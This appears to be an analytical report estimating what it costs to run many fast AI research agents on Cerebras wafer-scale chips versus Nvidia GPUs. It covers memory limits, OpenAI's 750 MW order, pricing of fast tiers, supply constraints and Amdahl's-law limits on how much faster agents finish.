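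Divided among 256 streams, this is about $80,000 of hardware and 4 kW of power per stream. Most of the expense is the hardware, which costs $16,000 a year when spread over five years. The electricity costs about $3,500 a year at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour.

A buyer would probably pay more than the $20 million. That figure works out to $500,000 per system, and Xie and colleagues estimate that Cerebras pays $450,000 just for the parts of a CS-3 and the separate server that stores idle caches. The wafer accounts for only about $20,000 of that. The custom masks for each batch add a substantial amount, and the power converters cost nearly as much as Cerebras pays TSMC. Cerebras also needs custom cooling, twelve programmable chips that convert the wafer's signals to Ethernet, and its own assembly line.

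The estimate was $350,000 before DRAM prices began to rise in late 2025, and the rise added $100,000. Although the machine is designed to avoid external memory, each cache server has 6 TB of DRAM.

Zacks Equity Research's *CBRS Q3 Earnings Beat Estimates, Revenues Rise on Strong Cloud Growth* (2026) reports that Cerebras had a 31% gross margin on hardware in the third quarter, which would put the selling price of a system with $450,000 in parts at about $650,000. That margin was unusually low because Cerebras was finishing deliveries under an older, cheaper contract. At a rounder figure of $1 million per wafer, the 40 systems would cost $40 million. One stream therefore costs about $80,000 to $160,000, depending on whether the operator pays Cerebras' costs or its prices.

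OpenAI's contract with Cerebras provides a rough check on the cost. Xie and colleagues report that Cerebras had $24.6 billion of contracted future revenue at the end of 2025, essentially all of it from OpenAI, for 750 megawatts over terms of three to four years. That is about $33 million per megawatt, or $8 to $11 million a year, including the rent and electricity that OpenAI reimburses. If one megawatt runs the 40 systems, each of the 256 streams costs OpenAI about $4 to $5 an hour. The cost would be higher if the 750 megawatts include power for cooling, because each megawatt would then run fewer wafers.

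The CS-4's wafers have the same 44 GB of SRAM, so V4 Pro would still need 40 of them. Xie and colleagues expect each wafer to cost about as much to build as before and to generate tokens nearly twice as fast, so the hardware cost per stream would stay about the same and the cost per token would almost halve. But total power would rise to about 1.7–1.8 MW, or nearly 7 kW per stream.

### How long contexts raise the count

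With the weights stored, 40 wafers have 960 GB of SRAM left, or 3.75 GB for each of 256 streams. In their calculator, Xie and colleagues assume an average request of about 96,000 tokens, the median in their sample of coding agents' requests. If the estimate of 40 systems uses the same assumption, V4 Pro's cache takes about 39 KB per token.

That cache is already very compact. At DeepSeek-V3's 70 KB per token, the same 256 requests would need 58 wafers. At Llama 3 70B's 0.33 MB per token, the caches alone would fill about 184 wafers, more than nine times as many as the weights do. Without recent progress in compressing caches, serving agents from SRAM would hardly be worth considering for a model of this size.

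The 960 GB has room for about 25 million tokens of context in total. The operator can divide them among many short streams or a few long ones:

| Context per stream | Streams on 40 wafers | Hardware per stream | Power per stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64,000 tokens | 385 | $52,000 | 2.6 kW |
| 96,000 tokens | 256 | $78,000 | 3.9 kW |
| 256,000 tokens | 96 | $210,000 | 10 kW |
| 1 million tokens | 25 | $800,000 | 40 kW |

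These figures use the $20 million estimate. The last row also has too few streams to keep all 40 wafers of the pipeline busy.

Cerebras plans around an average request of 64,000 tokens, according to Xie and colleagues. They think the average is this low only because the public service has a 128,000-token limit, so customers with longer requests can't use the service. Many of the sessions they recorded started with more than 100,000 tokens, because the agent first reads its instructions and the descriptions of its tools.

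Even 96,000 tokens may be too few for an automated researcher. The median prompt in SemiAnalysis' newer benchmark of coding agents is 140,000 tokens, and at that length there would be room for about 175 streams at $114,000 each. Memory has to cover the average prompt, which is longer than the median because a few requests are very long. On the other hand, 256 active streams could serve more than 256 agents if the operator moves each agent's cache to the DRAM servers while the agent waits for a tool.

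### What a lone stream costs

The $80,000 figure applies only if the other 255 streams are also running. A laboratory that wants one very fast AI researcher still needs a whole replica. For V4 Pro, that is at least 20 systems, which cost $10 to $20 million and draw 0.5 MW. If the laboratory already has the 40-system cluster and runs only one stream on it, that stream takes up $20 million of hardware and 1 MW.

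A stream running alone on the cluster would be hardly any faster, because the wafers form a pipeline. Each wafer handles about six streams together when all 256 are active, so removing the others would shorten the work on each wafer only a little.

The minimum cost is much lower with GPUs. Shan and colleagues used TileRT to run GLM-5 at 340 to 494 tokens per second on an eight-GPU server, which would cost about $500,000 at the rate of 16 GPUs per million dollars. GLM-5's weights at 8 bits take up nearly as much memory as V4 Pro's at 4 bits. If TileRT supported V4 Pro and ran it about as fast, the same server might give a single researcher a third to two thirds of the speed that Cerebras sells, at a twentieth of the cost or less.

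SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeekv4 Pro 0813 1.6T · Performance per Dollar*, a set of benchmark pages, reports that running V4 Pro on Nvidia's B300 costs $0.25 per million tokens with about 27 simultaneous requests and $1.49 with one, about six times as much. On 40 wafers, going from 256 streams to one would raise the cost per token about 250-fold.

Wafers therefore make very little sense for one agent, but they do make sense for an organisation that can keep hundreds of fast streams running, as a large AI company with many automated researchers could.

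### GPUs for the same money

Xie and colleagues estimate that a customer could buy five GB300 racks for the price of 24 CS-3s. Each rack has 72 GPUs and 20 TB of HBM, so the weights leave over 19 TB free for caches. The 24 wafers together have about 1 TB of SRAM, and the weights leave about 256 GB of it free.

This exchange rate depends on a price of $1 million per wafer. At 16 GPUs per million dollars, a rack costs $4.5 million, so the $24 million price of 24 wafers would buy a little over five racks. But the August estimate of "over $20M" for 40 systems implies about half that price per wafer, and the same 24 wafers would then buy only two or three racks. Xie and colleagues don't reconcile the two figures. The lower one looks like a cost of parts, so comparing it with Nvidia's selling price would favour Cerebras.

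How many slower streams could the racks serve? With so much memory, their bandwidth runs out first. Suppose that:

- each rack holds its own copy of the weights and reads all 800 GB for every token, since a large batch uses nearly all the experts
- each stream has the same 3.75 GB cache as on the wafers, and the GPUs read all of it for every token
- the GPUs achieve half of their combined 576 TB/s of bandwidth
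- neither machine has to read prompts, and the GPUs don't draft tokens ahead

At 100 tokens per second, a rack has 10 milliseconds per token and can read 2.9 TB in that time. Reading the weights uses 0.8 TB, which leaves 2.1 TB for caches, enough for about 550 streams. At 50 tokens per second, the same calculation gives about 1,300 streams per rack.

The comparison assumes the wafers generate 750 tokens per second, the maximum OpenAI advertised for GPT-5.6 Sol. Xie and colleagues expected any model with more than a trillion parameters and a million-token context window to run below 1,000 tokens per second.

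| Hardware | Streams | Tokens per second in each | Tokens per second in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 wafers | 68 | 750 | 51,000 |
| Five GB300 racks | 2,800 | 100 | 280,000 |
| Five GB300 racks | 6,600 | 50 | 330,000 |
| 40 wafers | 256 | 750 | 192,000 |
| Equivalent GB300 racks (about 8.3) | 4,600 | 100 | 460,000 |
| Equivalent GB300 racks (about 8.3) | 11,000 | 50 | 550,000 |

With 40 wafers, each fast stream takes the place of about 18 streams at 100 tokens per second. With 24 wafers, it takes the place of about 40, because the weights fill most of the SRAM and leave room for few streams. At the lower price per wafer, these numbers halve to about 9 and 20.

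A larger cluster is therefore much more efficient than a minimal one. Going from 24 to 40 wafers raises the cost by two thirds but nearly quadruples the number of streams, because all of the added SRAM can hold caches. Beyond that, more wafers improve efficiency less, and every added wafer adds another hop for each token.

SemiAnalysis' benchmark can be used to check the GPU estimate. It puts the cost of running V4 Pro on a GB200 rack at $0.077 per million tokens at 104 tokens per second per user, with each GPU costing $1.86 an hour. A GPU therefore processes about 24 million tokens an hour. The test used 8,000-token prompts and 1,000-token answers, so about one token in nine was output. Each GPU thus produces roughly 750 output tokens per second, enough for seven streams. Five racks would serve about 2,600 streams, close to the 2,800 in the table. At 46 tokens per second per user, the benchmark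 implies about 8,300.

The agreement is partly luck, because the benchmark used prompts a twelfth as long as the agents' median, which makes serving easier, but also older GPUs, which makes it harder. SemiAnalysis warns that its costs can look too low when separate chips handle prefill and decode, because it calculates them per prefill chip or per decode chip and not for the whole set. V4 Pro may read only part of its cache for each token, in which case GPUs could serve more streams than the table shows. The estimates could plausibly be off by a factor of two in either direction.

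The 100 tokens per second used here is ordinary for GPUs. Xie and colleagues call it realistic for Blackwell with a reasonable number of users. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 1.6T · Performance per dollar* shows AMD's MI355X reaching 188 tokens per second per user on recorded agent traffic, but at that speed each token costs more than eight times the chip's lowest listed cost per token.

### What customers pay for speed

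Anthropic introduced fast mode for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode trades your wallet for speed*, it was 2.5 times as fast as the standard mode and cost six times as much, at $30 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens. Willison (2026) noted in *Claude* that a launch discount halved the price until 16 February.

Xie and colleagues found that fast mode later slowed from over 100 tokens per second to about 70, while the standard service ran at about 40. Customers were still paying six times the standard price for 1.75 times the speed. The speed data came from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many AI providers. In April, 80% of SemiAnalysis's spending on AI went to Opus 4.6 in fast mode. When Opus 4.7 came out without a fast mode, many SemiAnalysis engineers stayed with the older model.

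Anthropic then cut the premium with Opus 4.8. According to its launch post, quoted in *Claude Opus 4.8 Fast Mode*, fast mode was still nominally 2.5 times as fast but cost only twice the standard price. Anthropic's *快速模式*, the Chinese edition of its fast-mode documentation, lists the same rate for Opus 4.8 and $40 per million output tokens for the newer Opus 5.5.

OpenAI does charge six times the standard rate for its fastest tier, with a temporary exception. These are the output prices in OpenAI's *Flagship models*, its price list for developers, alongside those for Anthropic's two versions of fast mode:

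| Model and tier | Standard, per million output tokens | Fast, per million output tokens | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, fast mode | $25 | $150 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, fast mode | $25 | $50 | 2 |
| GPT-6 Astra, Ultrafast | $50 | $300 | 6 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, Ultrafast | $10 | $60 | 6 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, Ultrafast, to 28 February 2027 | $40 | $120 | 3 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, Ultrafast, from 1 March 2027 | $40 | $240 | 6 |

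OpenAI's cheaper Fast mode costs twice the standard rate. GPT-6.2 Sol has the same Ultrafast ratios as GPT-6.2 Astra.

The sixfold price may not be the price of running a model on wafer-scale chips, though. Astra Ultrafast runs on GPUs, and the price list has no Ultrafast rate for GPT-5.6 Sol, the model OpenAI announced on Cerebras' hardware.

### Why the prices say little about costs

Prices for fast tokens depend heavily on how many a company can supply. In CNA's *Cerebras shares jump 17% on upbeat annual forecast, easing AI jitters* (2026), Cerebras' chief executive, Andrew Feldman, says the company lacked the capacity for a broad rollout of Ultrafast. A high price is one way to ration limited capacity. Zacks Equity Research puts the gross margin of Cerebras' cloud business at 46.9%, which means providing the service cost a little over half of what Cerebras charged. The margin rose from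 the previous quarter partly because new customers paid more.

Companies also use speed to separate customers who will pay a lot from those who won't. Xie and colleagues believe that fast mode for Opus 4.6 was Anthropic's most profitable product per token sold. This is an outsiders' guess, but the later price cut supports it. Better software may have made fast streams cheaper to serve, but to explain the whole price cut, it would have to reduce their cost relative to standard streams by two thirds. OpenAI's half-price offer on GPT-6.2 is even harder to explain by costs, because its end date was fixed in advance.

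The pricing of input tokens is another reason for doubt. Both companies apply the same price multiple to input and output, but Anthropic says the benefit of fast mode is in output tokens per second, not time to first token. Reading the prompt therefore presumably costs Anthropic about the same as in standard mode, yet customers pay a premium for it. For an agent that rereads a long context at every turn, that premium can be a large part of the bill.

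Memory is one of the main costs of a fast stream, but Anthropic and OpenAI have both dropped the higher rates they charged for long contexts on Opus 4.6 and Astra Ultrafast. Anthropic originally charged $225 instead of $150 per million output tokens for Opus 4.6 requests with more than 200,000 input tokens. It now charges the same rate across the whole million-token window. OpenAI charged $450 instead of $300 for long contexts on Astra Ultrafast in an earlier edition of its price list.

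On GPUs, the cost per token climbs steeply near a rack's maximum speed, so a single price ratio can't describe the cost of speed. For V4 Pro on a GB200 rack, going from 46 to 104 tokens per second adds only about 40% to SemiAnalysis' cost per token. But as the number of simultaneous requests falls from about 9,900 to 41, SemiAnalysis shows the cost rising about 17-fold, from $0.057 to $0.989 per million tokens.

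Prices are well above hardware costs even without a premium for speed. Fox's *DeepSeek V4 Pro API Pricing Calculator* lists V4 Pro's July 2026 prices as $0.435 per million input tokens and $0.87 per million output tokens. At those prices, a request with 8,000 new input tokens and 1,000 output tokens would cost a customer about $0.0044, while SemiAnalysis' lowest GB200 figures imply a hardware cost of about $0.0005. The difference has to cover idle machines, staff and profit, and SemiAnalysis' benchmark probably understates the hardware cost.

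### Does Cerebras cost about as much per token as GPUs?

Cerebras says its speed doesn't make tokens much more expensive. Its marketing director, Wang, told VentureBeat that for models with public prices, Cerebras charged in the "middle-upper range of GPU pricing". He said the company doesn't compete with the cheapest services, which might run Kimi K2.6 at 20 tokens per second.

Wang's price comparison covered mostly smaller models. When Xie and colleagues looked at Cerebras' public service in May, the largest model in full production had 120 billion parameters, and the largest in preview had 355 billion. Cerebras had withdrawn Llama 70B and 405B, and had never offered DeepSeek V3 or Kimi K2 on the service. Xie and colleagues suspect that the withdrawn models cost too much to serve. Cerebras has published no price for Kimi K2.6, the trillion-parameter model Wang was promoting, so his comparison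 leaves out models of the size where wafers should do worst.

Xie and colleagues argued in May that limited memory made it hard for Cerebras to serve large models economically, or even medium-sized ones with long contexts. They said OpenAI would have to accept much higher costs for a model above a trillion parameters and charge a premium to recover them. But they also thought compressed caches and enough simultaneous users might make Cerebras attractive for such models. By August, after OpenAI had put GPT-5.6 Sol on Cerebras's wafers, they were calling the CS-4 a "no-brainer" for customers who could sell the faster tokens.

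The V4 Pro calculation suggests that both sides could be right, depending on how full the cluster is. With all 256 places in use, the 40 wafers generate 192,000 tokens per second, compared with about 230,000 to 460,000 from GPUs that cost the same and run each stream at 100 tokens per second. Each token from the wafers would then cost 1.2 to 2.4 times as much, which fits Wang's description fairly well. At the low end of that range, each stream would run 7.5 times as fast for 20% more per token.

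The premium grows quickly as the cluster runs fewer streams. With 64 streams instead of 256, each token would cost about five to ten times as much as on well-used GPUs. Streams with contexts four times as long would raise the cost similarly, because only a quarter as many fit. An AI company running its own research agents can limit this premium somewhat by queueing work to fill idle places and having the agents summarise their earlier work to shorten their contexts.

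## How many fast AI researchers could the chips being built run?

The largest known order for these machines is OpenAI's agreement with Cerebras for 750 megawatts (MW) of computing capacity. A cluster of 40 wafers draws about 1 MW and runs 256 streams of a model the size of DeepSeek V4 Pro, so the full order would run about 190,000 streams. But Cerebras has delivered only a small part of the order, and OpenAI's customers will probably use much of the rest.

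### OpenAI's order

OpenAI and Cerebras signed the agreement in December 2025 and announced it on 14 January 2026. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Signs $10 Billion Deal With Cerebras for AI Computing* (2026) put its value at more than $10 billion, and later reports put it above $20 billion. Cerebras builds and hosts the machines in stages through 2028, and OpenAI pays to use them. According to Xie and colleagues, each stage lasts three to four years and can be extended to five. OpenAI can also buy another 1.25 GW, which would bring the total to 2 GW.

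Cerebras has to spend heavily on hardware and buildings before OpenAI pays for the capacity, as Tom's Hardware's *Cerebras shares plunge nearly 20% after missing earnings expectations* (2026) points out. To help, OpenAI lent it $1 billion at 6% interest, and waives the interest on any part Cerebras repays in computing capacity. OpenAI also got the right to buy 33.4 million Cerebras shares for almost nothing, but about 70% of them become available only as Cerebras delivers capacity.

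Those deliveries are late. *Cerebras Quartalszahlen*, a German article on third-quarter results, reports that by the end of September Cerebras had supplied less capacity than agreed. OpenAI has been collecting credits since 1 October, and each day of delay shortens the term of the delayed stage. The delays could last into 2027. The contract allows a stage to be cancelled if it is more than 90 days late. ServerNews' *Microsoft стала третьим клиентом-гиперскейлером Cerebras* (2026) reports that about 5% of the contract value is at risk and reports no cancellations so far.

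Cerebras' cloud revenue gives a rough idea of how much capacity it is running. The cloud business brought in $144.9 million in the third quarter, an annual rate of about $580 million. OpenAI's contract works out to $8 to $11 million per megawatt per year. If all cloud customers paid that rate, Cerebras would have 50 to 75 MW in service, enough for 13,000 to 19,000 streams. The true figure may be lower, because customers who buy smaller amounts probably pay more per megawatt.

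### Testing the estimate of 190,000 streams

At 1 MW per replica, 750 MW would power 750 replicas, or 30,000 wafers. At 256 streams per replica, they would run 192,000 streams. These totals are calculated from Xie and colleagues' estimate for V4 Pro, and neither company has endorsed them. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Streams on 750 MW |
|---|---|
| None | 192,000 |
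| Cooling and other building loads add 30% to the power | 148,000 |
| The model has 5 trillion parameters | 98,000 |
| The average context is 256,000 tokens | 72,000 |
| Cerebras installs CS-4s | about 110,000, each up to twice as fast |
| OpenAI gives researchers 10% of the capacity | 19,000 |

**Building loads.** The estimate of 1 MW for 40 systems covers only the machines. Zacks Equity Research describes Cerebras' data centre capacity as "gross" megawatts, which normally include cooling. If OpenAI's 750 MW is also gross, the deduction for cooling could be large, because the wafers need cold water. Cerebras' Oklahoma City site has a 6,000-ton chiller plant that cools water to 5 °C. The 30% in the table is an assumption.

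The GPUs that process prompts for the wafers will also need power. Cerebras claims that they raise throughput per megawatt fivefold, but 750 MW probably wouldn't run five times as many streams, because the estimate of 256 streams per replica already assumes that the wafers do no prefill. The GPUs would mostly help real clusters get closer to that number.

**Model size.** Xie and colleagues cite Elon Musk's claim that Anthropic's Opus has 5 trillion parameters. Musk runs a competitor, so the number is only a rough guide. At 4 bits, the weights of such a model would fill 57 wafers. If its caches were the same size as V4 Pro's, 256 streams would need another 22 wafers, for a total of about 79 per replica.

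Using a much smaller model would increase the number of streams only modestly. Xie and colleagues think that a 120-billion-parameter model could match GPT-5.5 within about a year. Such a model would be less than a thirteenth the size of V4 Pro, and its weights would take up only 60 GB. If Cerebras spread each replica over ten wafers and each stream still needed 3.75 GB of cache, the 30,000 wafers would run about 300,000 streams. That is only 1.6 times as many as with V4 Pro, because V4 Pro's caches already take up more than half of the memory.

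**Newer machines.** ServerNews reports that Cerebras plans to switch from the CS-3 to the CS-4 in the first quarter of 2027, so CS-4s or their successors will probably make up most of the 750 MW. A CS-4 wafer has the same memory as a CS-3 wafer but draws nearly twice the power, so OpenAI would get fewer streams per megawatt, each up to twice as fast. That makes 110,000 probably a better starting point than 192,000.

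**Customers.** OpenAI pays several million dollars a year for each megawatt and can sell the output. Ultrafast is already short of capacity, as CNA reported, so every stream OpenAI reserves for research makes the shortage worse. The 10% in the table is an illustration, and OpenAI could choose a much larger share if automated research proved valuable enough.

If all five changes applied together, the 750 MW would run about 16,000 streams, and OpenAI's researchers would get 1,600 of them. The plausible range therefore covers two orders of magnitude, and how OpenAI divides the capacity matters more than any of the technical assumptions.

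### AI 2027's copies and speeds

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a scenario in which a fictional company, OpenBrain, automates AI research. In March 2027, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of a superhuman coder, equivalent to 50,000 of the best human coders each working 30 times as fast as a human. In September, it runs 300,000 copies of a more capable model at about 50 times human thinking speed.

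Dean (2025) estimated the hardware behind these numbers in the scenario's compute supplement, *Compute Forecast*. He expected that by the end of 2027 the leading company could run about a million copies at 50 times human speed. This would take only 6% of its computing power, mostly because it would have specialised inference chips.

Dean equates 50 times human thinking speed with 500 words per second, or about 670 tokens per second. On this scale, 750 tokens per second is about 56 times human thinking speed. The last column below shows how much power each workforce would need on CS-3 clusters running a model like V4 Pro.

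| Workforce | Copies | Multiple of human speed | Tokens per second in each | Power on CS-3s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, March 2027 | 200,000 | 30 | 400 | 0.8 GW |
| *AI 2027*, September 2027 | 300,000 | 50 | 670 | 1.2 GW |
| *Compute Forecast*, end of 2027 | 1 million | 50 | 670 | 3.9 GW |
| OpenAI's full order, all used for research | 192,000 | 56 | 750 | 0.75 GW |

The full order would nearly match the March 2027 workforce in numbers and exceed it in speed, but it won't be complete by then. Most of Cerebras' new capacity will start running during 2027, and OpenAI's last stages are due in 2028. Running the September 2027 workforce would take more than the whole order, and running a million copies would take about twice the 2 GW that OpenAI could buy if it used its option.

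The authors have since revised the dates by which they expect such systems. Later dates would leave more time to build the chips. The comparison covers only the number of copies and their speed, not whether V4 Pro or any other model of its size could do the work of a superhuman coder.

GPUs running TileRT can also reach some of these speeds. But with only one stream per eight-GPU server, 200,000 copies would need 1.6 million GPUs, costing about $100 billion. Running the same number on wafers would cost $16 to $32 billion. OpenAI's GPU software for Astra Ultrafast may serve several fast streams per server, which would narrow the gap considerably.

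### Trading speed for copies

Dean's supplement assumes that a company with a fixed stock of chips can run more copies if each one runs more slowly. This tradeoff describes GPUs well.

Xie and colleagues point out that GPUs can run anything from many slow streams to a few fast ones, while wafers suit only the fast end of that range. Once the caches fill a wafer's SRAM, slowing the streams down doesn't make room for more of them.

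Agents could take turns, with their caches kept in ordinary DRAM between turns. If seven or eight agents shared each place, each would average about 100 tokens per second, and the 750 MW would run about 1.4 million agents, though total output would not rise. The same money spent on GPUs would run 1.7 to 3.5 million streams at that speed, depending on the price of a wafer. An AI company therefore largely chooses between fewer fast agents and more slow ones when it orders its chips, years before it knows how it will want to use them.

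### What limits the supply

The usual shortages in AI hardware affect Cerebras less than its competitors. In its results for the second quarter, Cerebras (2026) lists three scarce inputs that it doesn't use:

- HBM
- TSMC's 3-nanometre production lines
- CoWoS, the TSMC process that joins a processor to its HBM

Cerebras needs TSMC's 5-nanometre lines, and it says it has secured enough wafers for its planned growth. At about $20,000 each, 30,000 wafers would cost $600 million, a small part of a contract worth more than $20 billion. Filling the whole order with CS-4s would take only about 17,000 wafers.

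Turning those wafers into working systems is harder, because each one needs custom parts around it. Cerebras spent $549 million on property and equipment, including data centres, in the first half of 2026. Even if it had all gone into systems at $450,000 each, that would have paid for only about 1,200. The company plans to expand its manufacturing capacity more than tenfold during 2026, with new production lines at Flex, Sanmina and Rocket EMS. If it succeeds, it should be able to build enough systems to complete the OpenAI order by the end of 2028.

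Data centres are a more immediate problem. Cerebras' chief executive, Andrew Feldman, blamed the OpenAI delays on industry-wide shortages of land and power, not on chip production, according to CNA's *Cerebras shares surge as forecast raise, surprise profit ease AI spending worries* (2026). He has an interest in that explanation, but the company's forecast supports it. Cerebras expected cloud revenue to stay flat in the fourth quarter because it had no new buildings to put machines in.

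Cerebras has secured about 700 MW of data centre capacity for delivery by the end of 2027. According to ServerNews, more than three quarters of its planned capacity will be outside the United States, where political opposition to data centres has grown. The new sites include locations in Canada, France and Norway.

OpenAI also has to share this supply with Amazon, Oracle and Microsoft, which have all signed deals with Cerebras. Cerebras and Oracle plan to offer the service on Oracle's cloud in 2027. The machines for Oracle and Microsoft will run in those companies' own data centres, so the two companies will compete with OpenAI for systems more than for buildings.

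A less certain risk is that the wafers wear out. ServerNews reports that Culper Research, an investment firm, claims they fail after about two years of use. Culper has bet that Cerebras' share price will fall, so it profits if investors believe the claim. If the claim is right, Cerebras would have to replace about 15,000 of the 30,000 wafers every year, and the annual hardware cost of a stream would rise from about $16,000 to $40,000.

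Samsung makes Nvidia's Groq 3 chips on its 4-nanometre lines, so they don't compete with Cerebras' wafers for manufacturing capacity at TSMC. Nvidia announced full production of LPX racks in August 2026 but gave no production figures.

Each LPX rack holds 128 GB, so every 1,000 racks could store about 150 copies of V4 Pro's weights. The GPUs next to the racks would hold the KV caches, so the number of fast Groq streams would still depend on those GPUs and therefore on the supply of HBM.

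### Why total FLOP/s doesn't predict the number of fast copies

Forecasts of AI progress often measure a company's computing power in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), or in the number of H100s with the same total FLOP/s. This works reasonably well for training, but estimates of how many fast AI researchers the chips could run can be wrong by a factor of fifty.

A model with 32 billion active parameters needs about 64 billion operations per token, two for each active parameter. Forty wafers can perform 624 PFLOPS of dense arithmetic, enough for almost 10 million tokens per second, or 13,000 streams at 750 tokens per second each. But the wafers' memory has room for only 256 streams at typical context lengths, so they use about 2% of their arithmetic capacity.

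Counting chips in H100-equivalents can also overstate how many fast researchers they could run. By arithmetic speed, 40 wafers equal about 640 H100s. But in Erdil's model, H100s reach at most 122 tokens per second on Llama 3.1 405B, however many the operator buys. A company with a million H100s therefore couldn't run any very fast researchers on Llama, though a count of H100-equivalents would suggest it could run a huge number.

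Each of a chip's specifications limits something different:

| Specification | What it mainly limits |
|---|---|
| Memory capacity | How many copies the chips can hold, after the weights |
| Memory bandwidth | How fast each copy runs on GPUs, and how many can run at that speed |
| Delay within and between chips | How fast each copy runs on SRAM chips |
| Arithmetic speed | How quickly the chips read prompts, and total output with large batches |

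The number of copies that wafers can run depends almost entirely on their memory capacity. The CS-4 doubles both arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth but can't hold any more streams. The DRAM that Cerebras plans to stack on the CS-6 should make room for many more copies, though it won't necessarily make each one faster.

On GPUs, memory capacity sets only an upper limit on the number of streams. After storing V4 Pro's weights, a GB300 rack has room for about 5,100 caches of 3.75 GB each. But if the GPUs achieve half their maximum bandwidth, reading all those caches for every token would slow each stream to about 14 tokens per second. At that bandwidth, the rack can run only about 550 streams at 100 tokens per second each.

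Arithmetic speed matters most when an agent starts work. Reading a 96,000-token prompt with the same 32-billion-parameter example model takes about 6 quadrillion operations, not counting attention. A wafer running at full speed would do this in 0.4 seconds. One GB300 working at 4 bits would take about as long, at roughly a sixteenth of the price.

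## How much sooner does an agent finish when its tokens come faster?

An AI agent works in a loop of reading, reasoning, calling a tool and waiting for the result. Faster chips shorten only the time the model spends generating tokens.

*TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) recorded this loop in about 4,300 sessions from 43 developers who used the coding agents Claude Code and Codex for their own research work. On average, an agent called the model 8.8 times and used tools 10.8 times to complete one request. The median call had about 119,000 tokens of stored context and 875 new tokens to read, but the model wrote only 214 tokens in reply. Writing those takes about 4 seconds at 54 tokens per second, the speed OpenAI's figures imply for GPT-5.6 Sol's Standard tier, and 0.3 seconds at 750 tokens per second. At either speed, the agent then has to wait for a tool.

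### Amdahl's law

In 1967, the computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up one part of a job helps only as much as that part contributes to the total time. If a share f of the original time stays the same and the rest runs m times as fast, the whole job runs faster by a factor of

1 ÷ (f + (1 − f) ÷ m)

Suppose an agent spends an hour on a task, half of it generating tokens and half running tests. If its tokens come 14 times as fast, generating them takes about 2 minutes and the tests still take 30, so the agent finishes in about 32 minutes, or 1.9 times as fast. Even with instant tokens it would need 30 minutes, so the speedup can't exceed 2. In general, the maximum speedup is 1/f, where f is the share of the original time spent on anything other than generating tokens.

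The value of f depends on the starting speed as well as the task. After the speedup in this example, the tests take up 93% of the time, so generating tokens even faster could save at most the remaining 7%.

### Cerebras' timings of GPT-5.6 Sol

Cerebras compared GPT-5.6 Sol in Ultrafast mode, which writes up to 750 tokens per second, with the same model on OpenAI's standard service. Ultrafast mode finished tasks from GDPval, such as preparing legal, financial and engineering documents, 5.6 times as fast. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very difficult academic questions, it was 6.9 times as fast. OpenAI advertises that Ultrafast mode writes tokens up to 14 times as fast, and both measured speedups were less than half of that maximum.

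Rearranging Amdahl's formula gives f, the share of time that didn't speed up. If S is the measured speedup of the whole task, then f = (m/S − 1) ÷ (m − 1). The table shows f for the advertised ratio of 14 and for two lower ones.

| Actual ratio of token speeds | f for GDPval | Maximum speedup | f for Humanity's Last Exam | Maximum speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 12% | 8.7 | 8% | 12.6 |
| 10 | 9% | 11.5 | 5% | 20 |
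| 7 | 4% | 24 | 0.2% | over 400 |

With a ratio of 14, a GDPval task that took an hour on the standard service would take 10.7 minutes on Ultrafast. The agent would spend 6.9 of those minutes on work that faster tokens don't speed up. Doubling the token speed again, as Cerebras hopes to do with the CS-4, would save less than 2 minutes.

This evidence is weak, as the lower rows show, because "up to 14 times" is a nominal maximum and Cerebras didn't publish the speeds that the two services reached during the test. If the real ratio of speeds was 7, generating tokens took nearly all of the time on both benchmarks, and much larger speedups are still possible.

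Cerebras, which sells the hardware it was testing, ran the GDPval comparison on 31 July in Codex with the model's reasoning set to medium. A higher setting would make the model write more between tool calls, which would lower f. Cerebras used a "quality-matched" sample but didn't give its size or explain how it chose the tasks. Such a sample probably leaves out tasks on which one of the two runs went wrong, and those can take the longest.

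Cerebras also doesn't clearly say what it compared Ultrafast with to get the 6.9 figure for Humanity's Last Exam. In the only test on these questions for which it gives details, Sol Ultrafast answered all 2,500 in 11 hours and 11 minutes, while a different model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, needed 78 hours and 27 minutes, about seven times as long. If the 6.9 comes from that comparison, Amdahl's law doesn't apply, because two different models write different numbers of tokens for the same question.

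### Where agents' time goes

Independent researchers have found that agents often spend far more than 12% of their time on things other than generating tokens. In the sessions Zhu and colleagues recorded, tools took 59.8% of the response time and the model took 41.0%, with a slight overlap. These figures exclude the much longer waits for users' next requests.

Tools took a similar share of the time in scientific work. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) gave agents tasks such as estimating the redshift of galaxies from images or predicting how RNA molecules fold. The agents had 5 to 20 minutes to find a suitable specialist model and write code to run it. Tools took 54 to 73% of the time, although the language models wrote only 70 to 127 tokens per second. The smallest model wrote 1.8 times as fast as the largest one from the same family but completed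 only 1.2 times as many steps per minute.

Two benchmark studies differ on how much of a coding agent's time goes to running tools. *Not All AI Agents Are Equal* (2026) reports that running commands took 39% of the time on coding tasks. For agents that answered questions by searching local documents, the search took 62%. *AgentCgroup* (2026) reports that tools took only 13 to 24% of the time, but starting the agent and its isolated environment took another 31 to 48%. This startup happens once per task, so it would matter much less in a project that lasts for days.

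Other agents spend most of their time waiting for the model. In *Agentic AI Workload Characterization* (2026), Yuan, Nayak and colleagues ran Claude Code with open models on five benchmarks, and tools took 2 to 29% of the time. In *OSWorld-Human* (2025), an agent that operates a computer through its screen spent 76 to 96% of its time on planning and reflection, and needed more than 40 minutes for a single task.

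The table applies Amdahl's law to these measurements, assuming that all the model's work runs 14 times faster and everything else takes as long as before.

| Study | Type of work | Time outside the model | Speedup from 14 times faster tokens | Maximum speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Developers' everyday research work | 59% | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| Wiedmann and colleagues | Scientific tasks | 54–73% | 1.3–1.7 | 1.4–1.9 |
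| *AgentCgroup* | Coding tasks, including start-up | 55–60% | 1.6–1.7 | 1.7–1.8 |
| *Not All AI Agents Are Equal* | Coding tasks | 39% | 2.3 | 2.6 |
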